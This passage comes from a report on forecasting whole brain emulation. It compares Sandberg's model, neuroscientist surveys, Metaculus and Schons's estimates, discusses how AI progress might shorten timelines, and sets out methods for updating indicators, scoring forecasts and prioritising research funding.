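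The most closely clustered half of Sandberg's scenarios have an overshoot below 1,000, but a quarter of all scenarios reach several billion and a tenth reach 10^16. At 10^16, one dollar would pay to run ten billion emulations, more than the number of people alive. These cases combine an unexpectedly simple brain, a late breakthrough and one of the extreme computing curves. Sandberg doubted their plausibility, and their reliance on extreme curves is a good reason to ignore them. An overshoot of tens or hundreds can occur without an extreme curve if there is a long wait for scanning or neuroscience.

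The overshoot estimates also leave out electricity. Sandberg estimated energy use separately and found that most scenarios need far more power than a living brain, and some need more than the world's current electricity production. The model does not delay those scenarios or include the cost of their electricity, so emulation may arrive later than it predicts when hardware is the bottleneck. Emulations need very little power in late scenarios, but only because Sandberg extended the historical trend in energy efficiency. After about 2050, that trend increasingly approaches or passes the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Exceeding that limit would require reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

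### Which trends can be extrapolated

A trend is more likely to continue if its funding does not depend on emulation. The inputs to a forecast fall into three groups according to who pays for them.

| Who pays | Examples | Evidence available | How to forecast it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass market | Processors, memory | Decades of prices and speeds | Extend the trend, with a range |
| Research and medicine | Microscopes, electrodes, tracing software | A few large projects; disputed doubling times | Extend the trend a few years and use published plans |
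| Emulation projects only | Scanning at human scale, inferring function from structure, fidelity tests | No series | Ask experts and show several scenarios |

Millions of customers buy processors, so no single buyer's decision changes the trend much, but their needs differ from those of brain modellers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that a brain simulation cannot use the fastest circuits in AI chips, which only multiply dense tables of numbers. An Nvidia H100 would run a brain simulation at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly a fifteenth of the speed cited earlier for AI work. A human emulation that required 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would need about 200,000 H100s. If manufacturers devote a growing share of each chip to AI, the price trend for AI computing will overstate progress toward emulation.

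Research equipment depends on grants and a few laboratories, so a published plan may be a better guide to future progress than a curve fitted to past data. Schons reports that the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Plans like these can slip, but it is easy to notice when they do.

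The capabilities that only emulation projects need are the hardest to forecast. By the memo's estimate, spending on emulation itself is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so one donor with a billion dollars could disrupt any trend. But according to the memo, a field of a few hundred people could not use the money quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years. The neuroscience in Sandberg's model belongs mostly in this group, so the model's 30-year spread reflects the uncertainty better than a fitted trend would.

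### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Another method is to ask people directly when they expect brain emulation. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, and asked the same about a mouse and a human.

| Organism | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
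| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Each entry is the median answer to a separate question. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that their behaviour is indistinguishable. This is a much stricter criterion than Sandberg's runnable model.

The human dates are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from a list of years spaced ten apart up to 2095, followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone who expected 2112 would have had to answer 2125. Only 230 of the 312 participants completed the survey, and the questions about dates came near the end.

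The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 62% chance that anyone could, even in theory, build an emulation that reproduces an animal's long-term memories from a complete structural map of its brain and detailed recordings of its cells. Without recordings from that animal, the chance fell to 40%. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. Perhaps many respondents thought future scientists would have other kinds of data, or had a looser kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates. They may also not have compared the two answers.

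Forecasting platforms collect estimates from volunteers, who can revise them. In October 2025, the community estimate for Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, based on 173 forecasters. On a related question, 41 forecasters gave a median estimate of $7,620 for the cost of running the first human emulation for one subjective hour, with a range from $138 to $381,000.

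If a computer lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours, running one emulation at $7,620 an hour costs about $270 million over the computer's life. That gives a rough overshoot of 0.004, and even at $138 an hour the overshoot is only 0.2. The forecasters therefore seem to expect the first emulation to be near the limit of what a project can afford, as it is when hardware is the last requirement to be met.

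Schons is the most optimistic of the recent forecasters. He expects an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. Either could also cost ten times as much, he says. He expects the first emulations to be generic because modellers will have to combine data from many individuals.

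| Forecast | Year made | Human emulation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Median 2064 | Emulation succeeds eventually |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Median 2125 | None; "never" was an option |
| Metaculus | 2025 | November 2073 | None stated |
| Schons | 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Small brains first; optimistic funding |

By 2075, Sandberg's model gives an unconditional chance of about 54%, Metaculus slightly over 50%, and the median neuroscientist 10%. The different definitions probably explain some of this gap, but not all of it. Neuroscientists should know more than the others about how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model, the input with the least data, but they have no special knowledge of future computing prices. A better survey would ask them only about the neuroscience, for example how long it would take if scanning and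 computing were free, and use a model to combine their answers with the other inputs. The agreement between Sandberg and Metaculus deserves little weight, since the Metaculus forecasters may well have read his work.

### How AI progress could change the dates

Most of these forecasts include little about AI, although it could speed up several of the inputs at once. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* covers this possibility in the most detail. The author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, and expects emulation to be decades away without it. On that view, the useful thing to forecast is the delay between AGI and emulation. The figures below are rough because much of the supporting arithmetic is in appendices that the author wrote using the AI model Claude and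 describes as less polished.

| Step | Time needed after AGI | What AI cannot hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature |
| Test the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each scan takes weeks |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in order, so we add their times instead of taking the longest one. The total is 7 to 20 months. The memo's own estimate is about six months if everything works the first time, and quite possibly more than a year.

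This looks too fast. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in two to four months would take between 48,000 and 96,000 microscopes. It also estimates that manufacturers make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. The 16,000 figure assumes that microscopes could image at synaptic resolution as fast as current ones do at a coarser resolution. At the speeds demonstrated so far, the memo estimates that the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years with expansion microscopy or about 190,000 with electron microscopes. Testing would also take time. Even if a mouse emulation ran faster than real time, checking that it behaves normally for a year would take a year, because researchers would have to compare it with living mice over that period.

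AI would speed up some inputs much more than others. Tracing and proofreading are software problems, and the memo predicts that they will become almost free. Better programs could also reduce the computing needed for an emulation. The memo estimates that updating synapses only when spikes arrive, together with other savings, would cut the requirement from 200,000 or more H100 chips to between 10,000 and 40,000, although it notes that there is little evidence for some of the savings. If the estimate is right, a large company could already afford the hardware, which would no longer be the likely bottleneck.

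Chemistry, microscopy and animal experiments would speed up much less. Suppose a project takes 30 years, of which 20 are design and analysis and 10 are physical work. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 12 years, which is only 2.5 times faster. Even if design and analysis were instant, the project would take 10 years. Schons similarly doubts that gains from AI will multiply along a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps.

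Forecasters on Metaculus are far more sceptical than the memo about a quick arrival after AGI. In December 2024, the 49 people who answered *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* gave it a 1.5% chance, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. They were forecasting what will actually happen, whereas the memo is about how fast an all-out effort could go. AI might remove the reason for such an effort. The memo argues that emulations would cost far more than AI systems for the same intellectual work, so companies would have little reason to pay for them.

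The two sources agree that emulation is unlikely to come first. Forecasters give it only a 1% chance in response to Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* The question counts an emulation as successful only if the emulated person functions, lasts and is sane.

A forecast can include AI by giving separate estimates for futures with and without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can do most neuroscience research by 2045. If it can, the forecaster gives emulation by 2055 a 30% chance, and otherwise 5%. The overall chance is

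0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

Nine tenths of that total comes from the futures with capable AI, so the estimate depends mainly on the 30%. That figure has to account for both how fast the physical work could go with AI and whether anyone would still want to pay for it.

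## Updating the indicators and the forecast

A forecast of emulation has to change when its inputs do. An input can change because someone collects new data, finds a better way to measure, or learns something about what an emulation requires. Anyone tracking progress should record the reason for each revision, because that reason determines what to do with the old figures.

| What changed | Example | What to do with the series | Effect on the forecast |
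|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A team publishes the cost of another fish map | Add one point | Refit the trend |
| Measuring rule | Storage estimates assume one byte per voxel instead of two | Recalculate every old value | None, except to correct an earlier mistake |
| Requirement | A spiking model turns out to be enough for a fly | Leave it alone | The target moves, and the date may move by decades |

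One event can require two kinds of revision. A finished zebrafish map would add a data point, and it would also show how many neurons a larva has, which would change the denominator of every percentage for that animal.

### New data

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much to trust a trend in the cost of a technology. They treat the cost as a random walk with drift:

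y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost in a given year, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treats each year's deviation from it as temporary. In a random walk, each shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from the fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

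The forecast for τ years ahead is today's y plus τ times the estimated drift. If the estimate uses m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the drift is known exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same data. The table shows the factor by which a forecast would typically be off if the estimated K were 0.12.

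| Yearly changes in the data | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The cost per neuron of a connectome falls in the top row. That series has only three projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, and they give two changes, which are too few for the formula to provide error bars.

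One way round this is to borrow K from other technologies. Across their data, Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in 39 years, a rate of ln(165)/39, or 0.13 a year, which suggests a K of about 0.12. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so the gaps between them do no harm and m is 39. With K taken as known, the fraction in front drops out, and the standard deviation of the forecast for 2040 is

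0.12 × √(15 + 15²/39) = 0.55.

The central forecast for 2040 is about $14 per neuron, the price at which a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion. The 95% range is about $5 to $41. By the same calculation, the chance that the cost is $14 or less is 2.5% in 2034 and 97.5% in 2052.

Even this range is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, and a moderate correlation of this kind would widen the range by about a third. They also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs were not clearly falling, so their errors describe only technologies already known to improve. The biggest problem is that the series mixes animals. Farmer and Lafond call finding units that keep their meaning over time a "ubiquitous problem", and a neuron is a poor unit when a mouse neuron costs ten times as much to map as a fish neuron. Starting from the rodent cost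 moves the central date from 2040 to 2057, a shift almost as large as the whole range.

The error bars are still useful for judging whether a new figure is a surprise. For 2030, the old trend gives about $52 per neuron, with a range of $30 to $91, so a fish map at $40 per neuron would not be surprising. The $1 per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues show for 2030 would be far outside the range. The cost would have to fall by about 60% a year to reach it. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's table, fell by an average of 57% a year. Anyone who accepts the $1 figure should therefore do so because of evidence about automated proofreading.

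Suppose the figure for 2030 turns out to be $20. The estimated halving time drops only from 5.3 years to 4.5, but the forecast now starts from $20, so the predicted date for reaching $14 moves from 2040 to 2032. Fitting a line would give a later date, because much of the drop would count as noise. Before accepting the eight-year change, a tracker should check that the new project covered the same steps in a similar animal.

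Forecasters can also predict costs from cumulative production instead of time, since people get better at making things with practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that production predicts costs only slightly better than time does, and that the two methods' errors are usually in the same direction and of similar size. Forecasts based on production would be hard to make for connectomes anyway, as so few exist.

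### Changed measuring rules

The 2025 report shows how a changed rule can be mistaken for a new development. Its October 2025 preprint and finished web edition give different figures for several of the same quantities.

| Quantity | Preprint | Web edition | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whole brain" | 90% of neurons | 95% of neurons across 95% of the volume | Stricter definition |
| Mouse brain scan | About 1 exabyte | About 0.5 exabytes | One byte per voxel instead of two |
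| Human brain scan | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 1–1.4 zettabytes | The same |
| Running a mouse brain | About 0.1 petaFLOP/s | 5–10 petaFLOP/s | Probably a correction |

Zanichelli and colleagues give no reasons for the changes on the website, but the storage figures are easy to check. In the preprint, they put a mouse brain at about 500 petavoxels (500 × 10^15) and a human brain at 1.2 zettavoxels, and state that they assume two bytes per voxel for the human brain. For the mouse, two bytes per voxel gives 1 exabyte and one byte gives 0.5. The human range also halves exactly. The web edition's slightly smaller mouse brain, at 420–460 mm³, cannot explain the drop, since it would still need more than 0.8 exabytes at two bytes per voxel.

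Other estimates for the mouse vary even more. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives 85.7 petabytes, using 18 nm voxels at one byte each. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives 20–30 petabytes. Where possible, the table converts estimates to the same basis of 10 nm voxels at one byte each.

| Source | Published figure | Conversion | Same rule |
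|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative prospects*, 2024 | 85.7 petabytes | × (18 ÷ 10)³ | 500 petabytes |
| Preprint, 2025 | 1,000 petabytes | ÷ 2 | 500 petabytes |
| Web edition, 2026 | 500 petabytes | None | 500 petabytes |
| Google | 20–30 petabytes | Voxel width or compression needed | Unknown |

The three dated figures for storage needs are identical when calculated by the same rule, but as published they rise nearly twelvefold in a year and then halve. Google's figure would be consistent with uncompressed voxels 25–29 nm wide, or with smaller voxels if the data were compressed.

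The computing figures are harder to reconcile. Schons gives 1–10 million operations a second per neuron, or up to 0.7 petaFLOP/s for the mouse, which is closer to the preprint's figure than to the web edition's. The web edition's total works out to 70–140 million per neuron. More frequent updating of synapses could explain the increase, as suggested earlier, but the preprint already describes its main computing estimates as updating at every step. It also concludes that a mouse brain would need a small cluster of graphics processors. The preprint's tenth of a petaFLOP/s is about a tenth of what one H100 chip can do, whereas the web edition's 5–10 petaFLOP/s would take five to ten chips. The new figure therefore fits the preprint's conclusion better, which suggests that the change corrected a mistake.

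If hardware improves tenfold every 6.5 years, a forecaster who mistook the increase for a new discovery about brains would add 11 to 13 years to any date that depended on hardware. The forecast for the mouse should hardly change, because ten chips are already affordable and other requirements will be met later.

The stricter definition of "whole brain" does not change any organism's status, since the best recordings of the zebrafish (80% of neurons) and the worm (50%) fall short of both the old threshold (90%) and the new one (95%). But a tracker who published progress as a share of the threshold would have to lower the zebrafish's figure from 89% (80 ÷ 90) to 84% (80 ÷ 95). It is better to publish the raw percentage, which would stay at 80%. The new condition on volume can't be applied to an old study that counted neurons without measuring the volume they came from. A tracker should list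 such a study as "unknown", not as a failure.

These updates are much easier if the tracker stores the components of each figure. With the tissue volume, voxel width and bytes per voxel, its maintainers can recalculate a storage figure under any rule, which they can't do from a total such as "1 exabyte" alone. When a component is missing, they can estimate a conversion from studies that give figures under both the old and new rules, and mark the converted values as estimates. Publishing the old and new series side by side for at least one review would let readers see how much of a change came from the new rule.

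Each figure also needs a label marking it as measured, calculated or projected. By the preprint's calculation, twenty microscopes with 91 beams each could scan a mouse brain in about four years. No one has done this, and the estimate assumes the top of the preprint's range for real-world speed. At the bottom of the range, the scan would take eight years. Errors and missing labels spread because other writers rely on the report. For example, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* used it as the main source.

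### Changed assumptions in the 2014 model

A changed assumption leaves the measured series alone and alters the model that uses them. In the model by Sandberg, the scanning date is the year serious research starts plus the time the research takes. The start is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2014 to 2044, so it averages 2029. Making the negative draws of the scanning time positive raises its average from 10 years to

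10 × √(2/π) × e^(−1/2) + 10 × (1 − 2 × 0.159) = 11.7 years.

The mean scanning date is about 2041. If a forecaster decides that serious research started in 2026, the mean moves to 2038, and the standard deviation falls from about 12 years to 8 because the start date is no longer uncertain.

That update depends on a judgement about whether the shift Sandberg meant has happened by 2026. He meant a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain. If it has not happened, the forecaster should instead rule out the years that have passed and keep the rest of the range.

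| Assumption about the start | Mean start | Mean scanning date |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2014–2044 | 2029 | 2041 |
| Started in 2026 | 2026 | 2038 |
| Not started yet, 2026–2044 | 2035 | 2047 |
| New 30-year range, 2026–2056 | 2041 | 2053 |

The forecast date differs by nine years depending on whether the forecaster counts research as having started. The case for "not started" looks stronger, since the largest funded plans are for mouse brains and no one has an industrial programme to scan a human one. The last row is misleading because a forecaster who resets the 30-year range at every review will push the date back by a year each year, regardless of research progress.

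If the start moves three years earlier, the neuroscience date moves with it, but the final arrival date doesn't change in runs where hardware comes last. The median arrival date therefore moves by a different amount, and the forecaster has to rerun the whole model instead of subtracting three years from the median.

Sandberg's paper is a good example of how to record such changes. It lists what each version added, and when he replaced the computing data in version 1.2, he kept the old results in an appendix, so readers can see how much the new data changed them.

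### What an insect emulation would change

The level of detail is the requirement most likely to change soon. In May 2026, the Allen Institute suggested that researchers might emulate a small animal's brain within several years. Bayes' rule shows how far such a result should shift a forecaster's beliefs:

P(level | pass) = P(level) × P(pass | level) ÷ P(pass).

Sandberg's model draws the level of detail required for emulation from a bell curve centred on level 5 (electrophysiology), with a standard deviation of one level. Rounded to whole levels, this gives a 31% chance that a spiking network (level 4) or a coarser model is enough. Suppose a team builds a level 4 model of a fly and tests whether it keeps what the fly had learned and responds correctly to stimulation. The pass probabilities below are invented.

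| Level that is enough | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or coarser | 31% | 60% | 78% | 16% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 16% | 45% |
| 6 or finer | 31% | 5% | 6% | 39% |

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure here, because a level 4 model could fail for reasons unrelated to its level of detail, such as missed synapses or a badly chosen neuron model. If the team had ruled out most of these other causes by testing its methods on artificial tissue, the chance of passing when level 4 is enough might be 90%. A failure would then cut the 31% to 5%.

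The size of an update depends on the test as well as the result. Almost any network could produce the behaviour in Eon's fly video, so the chance of a pass might be 90% if level 4 is enough and 85% if it isn't. A pass would then raise the probability that level 4 is enough only from 31% to 32%.

Unpublished failures would also distort the update. If ten teams each tried independently and the public heard only that at least one had passed, the figure should rise to 45%, not 78%, because a lucky pass is more likely among ten attempts than in one. Teams should therefore register their attempts in advance. Forecasters should write down their own probabilities before the result is known, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a failed test was unfair.

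A fly result may not carry over to humans. Suppose there is a 70% chance that humans need the same level of detail as flies, and that otherwise the fly result provides no information about humans. After a pass, the chance that level 4 is enough for a human is 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 31%, or 64%. After a failure, it is 21%.

In the 2008 roadmap's table, level 4 needs a ten-thousandth of the computing power of level 5, so at the price trend used earlier, its hardware would be available about 26 years sooner. A pass makes that earlier date about twice as likely. The date of emulation would move less, because scanning or neuroscience might then be the last to be ready. Repeated failures at finer and finer levels could delay the forecast date, and could also make emulation unlikely ever to be feasible. In Sandberg's model, this happens if emulation needs more than 10^27 million instructions per second,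 roughly what a model of the brain's proteins would take.

### Who keeps the record

Much of the data is already public. Zanichelli and colleagues report that their 24 datasets contain 2,086 data points, and that the formulas in their cost calculator come with units and inputs that anyone can check. In *Data Repository*, Zanichelli and Schons invite users to report errors and submit corrections or new data through GitHub, a site for sharing code. The licence lets anyone reuse the data with credit. Zanichelli and colleagues have also archived a numbered Version 1, so forecasters can state which data they used.

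The repository most needs a change log that gives reasons. GitHub records which number changed and when, but a reader who finds 1 exabyte replaced by 0.5 also needs to know whether the figures for the brain, the microscopy or the data storage changed. A useful entry would contain the old value, the new value, the kind of revision, the reason and the effect on the forecast. Reconciling figures within the team would also help. In October 2025, Schons put the largest fruit fly recordings at 1% of neurons, or about 1,400, while the figure in the preprint of the same month was tens of thousands.

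A different group, with expertise in the biology, should revise the assumptions about what emulation requires. Carboncopies hosts a group that is revising the 2008 roadmap through workshops, drafts open to public comment and sections published in peer-reviewed journals. That process is too slow for adding new data but suits questions such as which level of detail to assume.

No one yet has the job of issuing forecasts and scoring them. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a body modelled on Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. They put it among projects costing about $1 million or more. At $150,000 per person a year, a million dollars would pay two people for a little over three years. They also list a reporting checklist for neuroscience journals among projects costing about $100,000 or more. The checklist could save the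 body much of its work if journals used it to require authors to publish the parts of each figure. The forecasters should not assess their own models.

Reviews should happen on fixed dates, perhaps every year for the data and every three years for the measurement rules. Trackers that update only when there is news will record breakthroughs but miss deadlines that pass without an announcement. A validated insect emulation, or a well-controlled attempt that failed, would justify an extra review.

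Forecasts about human emulation will take decades to score, so trackers need nearer ones. Several already exist.

| Forecast | Source | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fully proofread zebrafish map | Schons | End of 2026 |
| Scan of a thirtieth of a mouse brain | US National Institutes of Health | 2028 |
| $1 per neuron | Zanichelli and colleagues | 2030 |
| Accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons | Schons | 2029–2034 |

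A simple way to score a probability is to square its difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the zebrafish map a 70% chance of being finished by the end of 2026 scores 0.09 if it is and 0.49 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The scorer should use the definitions in force at the time of the forecast, because a later change could make a wrong forecast count as right.

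Farmer and Lafond's method can pool short series of numerical forecasts. It divides each error by its expected size, which puts errors in costs, speeds and neuron counts on one scale, although Farmer and Lafond tested it only on costs. Ten indicators reviewed yearly would yield 30 errors in three years. If the 95% ranges are right, only one or two of the 30 should fall outside them. Six or seven would suggest that the ranges are too narrow, though a single event, such as a cut in research funding, can make several forecasts miss together.

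## Using the indicators to direct research and funding

Funders have to decide what to pay for, so they need more than a forecast of when whole brain emulation will arrive. They can start by working out which requirement is likely to be met last and how much money would speed it up. Before committing that money, they should pay for any cheap measurement that could change their decision.

### From bottleneck to budget

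Extra money brings emulation sooner only if it speeds up the requirement that would otherwise be met last. Sandberg and Bostrom add that requirements differ in "funding elasticity", meaning how much progress extra money buys. Funders can speed up scanning or computing fairly easily by paying for more microscopes or processors. Progress in understanding how neurons work depends less on money.

The table shows how a funder might compare three uses of $100 million. All the inputs are invented.

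| Requirement | Chance it comes last | Years the money would save | Expected gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Scanning | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Understanding | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |

Scanning is the best use of the money here, although understanding is twice as likely to be the bottleneck. But these gains are upper limits. If scanning would otherwise be ready only two years after everything else emulation needs, speeding it up by five years brings emulation forward by only two. The expected gain from funding scanning then falls to 0.6 years, and understanding becomes the better choice.

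The chances in the second column also depend on the project. Hardware was the most common bottleneck in Sandberg's 2014 model, but the model covered emulating a human brain decades from now, so this result doesn't help estimate the chances for a fish project this decade.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that once the basic problems were solved, new funding would go into scaling up methods that already worked. Early funders therefore have the most influence over the basic research, but they also take the most risk. Schons gives the example of the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion over a decade. Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder than expected. No wiring diagram of a whole rodent brain exists, so neither project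 had one to work from.

### Paying for information first

A measurement is worth buying if it could change an expensive decision. Suppose a funder planning to scan a mouse brain has to decide whether to label molecules as well as trace the wiring. Labelling adds $100 million. If the funder leaves it out and the labels later prove necessary, a second scan will cost $300 million. If the chance of that is 60%, leaving out the labels costs $180 million on average, so the funder should include them.

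An experiment that settled the question beforehand would reduce the expected cost of labelling to 60% of $100 million, or $60 million, so the funder should pay up to $40 million for it. If the chance that the labels are needed were 95%, the experiment would be worth only $5 million, because the funder would almost certainly include them anyway. Real experiments usually leave some doubt, so they are worth less than these amounts.

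Zanichelli and colleagues published a project list that includes several purchases of this kind. For about $100,000 or more, a funder could pay for an analysis of which missing data matter most in each organism. For about $10 million or more, researchers could record and scan 5 to 20 individual insects to see how much they differ.

### Are data the bottleneck?

Zanichelli and colleagues argue that data are now the main barrier, and they make a strong case that data are a bigger barrier than hardware. They estimate that researchers' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, whereas computing per dollar grows about 35-fold per decade at the price trend used earlier. A modern laptop can already run a model of an insect's brain.

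Their claim that algorithms are not the barrier is weaker. At the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Randal Koene argued that researchers should prioritize turning data into models, not just collecting it. He also wanted methods to stop errors from accumulating. In their preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and better algorithms will have to be part of any solution.

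One proposed strategy divides the work between small animals and mammals. In worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, researchers would record activity, map the wiring and label molecules in the same individuals, then find out which details a faithful model must include. Meanwhile, engineers would develop technology for mammals, including cheaper mapping, methods for inferring function from structure, and computers with faster memory and links.

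*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains why the first part needs several individuals. Suppose researchers have both recordings and maps of the brains of ten fish. They could use eight to work out how structure determines activity, then try to predict the activity of the other two from their maps alone. Good predictions would give modellers some reason to trust the method in an animal whose brain they could map but not fully record.

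Zanichelli and colleagues think startups and focused research organisations may be better suited to this work than university laboratories. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit set up to build a particular tool or dataset.

### Small animals first, or the mouse?

Supporters of starting with small animals disagree about which to choose. Asterisk argues for the worm because it has the simplest available brain, while Schons thinks the zebrafish is the most likely first success. Both favor fully emulating a small brain before attempting a mammal's.

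The first argument for going straight to the mouse is that its brain is similar to ours. Google describes the mouse brain as small enough to be feasible and close enough to ours to be informative, and quotes the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who calls the mouse brain "a miniature version of a human brain".

Experience with flies may also save less work on mammals than one would hope. According to the Simons Foundation (2021), researchers had to work out again how to stain, cut and scan mammalian tissue. A single mouse neuron can be as long as an entire fly brain.

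Medicine provides another argument. E11 Bio (2024) wants mouse connectomes to become routine so that researchers can compare healthy and diseased brains. It says proofreading accounts for more than 90% of the total cost. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio expects to deliver a mouse connectome with its partners for $100 million, five years after its tools are complete.

But these are arguments for mapping a mouse brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues also support. Emulating one is a different proposal, and its main advocate is Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* promises "an engineering sprint mentality" rather than decades of research.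 It claims the company has scanned 1.81 mm³ of mouse brain and now scans 1 mm³ a month, at a hundredth of the cost of existing methods.

At that rate, scanning the rest of a 440 mm³ brain would take about 37 years. Finishing within two years would require scanning about 18 mm³ a month and leave no time to trace the neurons or build and test the model. Eon says its scanning is accelerating, but the two-year plan is not credible without a published schedule showing an increase of that size.

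The better argument for starting small is that researchers cannot record activity across a whole mouse brain. Schons thinks they may not manage it until late this century, if at all. Modellers will therefore have to infer most of a mouse's neural activity from structure, and they could check such a method across a whole brain only in small animals. Researchers have already recorded and scanned the same cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and more such samples are worth funding because modellers could use them to learn directly from mouse neurons how structure relates to activity. However, these samples would not test whether a whole-brain model works.

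The order also affects expected cost. Suppose a small-animal project costs $200 million and a mouse project $1 billion, and the funder will pay for the mouse only if the first project succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, the expected spending is $700 million, against $1 billion for going straight to the mouse. The saving is worthwhile only if a failure in the small animal means the mouse project would probably have failed too. If a fly model failed because of something peculiar to flies, the funder would have cancelled a mouse project that might have worked.

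### Working out a budget

Zanichelli and colleagues group possible projects by cost.

| Funding | Examples |
|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | Benchmarks for models; catalogue of public datasets |
| $1 million or more | Labelling about 100 molecules in neural tissue; seed funding for new organisations |
| $10 million or more | Imaging and reconstructing 10 mm³ of mouse brain; an end-to-end worm project |
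| $100 million or more | Insect-scale emulation; first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion or more | Mouse emulation; partial human connectomes |
| $10 billion or more | An international human emulation project, in a decade or more |

They estimate that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The online calculator from Zanichelli and colleagues lets users choose an organism and an imaging method, and breaks down the cost. Users can change one assumption at a time to see which affects the total most.

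The same can be done by hand for an invented five-year project on ten zebrafish larvae. The example uses the mapping prices given earlier, Schons's estimate that an hour of recorded activity costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, and assumed figures for staffing and equipment.

| Item | Calculation | Current mapping price | Automatic proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten maps | 100,000 neurons × $100 each, or $300,000 per map | $100 million | $3 million |
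| Recordings | 10 fish × 10 hours × $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Staff | 60 people × 5 years × $150,000 | $45 million | $45 million |
| Equipment and labelling | Assumed | $30 million | $30 million |
| Total | | $176 million | $79 million |

The result depends mostly on the price of mapping. Doubling the number of fish adds $101 million at the current price but only $4 million with automatic proofreading, which would make staff the largest cost. The recording figure is probably too low, because the team that recorded and scanned a single zebrafish needed hundreds of attempts. If each usable fish took ten attempts, recordings would cost $10 million.

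A billion dollars could be enough to emulate a mouse brain only if proofreading is automated. At the midpoints of the Wellcome Trust ranges given earlier, proofreading with PATHFINDER would cost about $175 million and imaging $250 million, leaving $575 million for recordings, modelling and testing.

The next most important assumption is the number of molecules to label. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that costs rise in proportion to the number of staining and imaging rounds. At $250 million a round, four rounds would use up the whole $1 billion.

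### People and money as indicators

The resources going into the field can also be tracked, though the available figures are rough.

| Input | Latest estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
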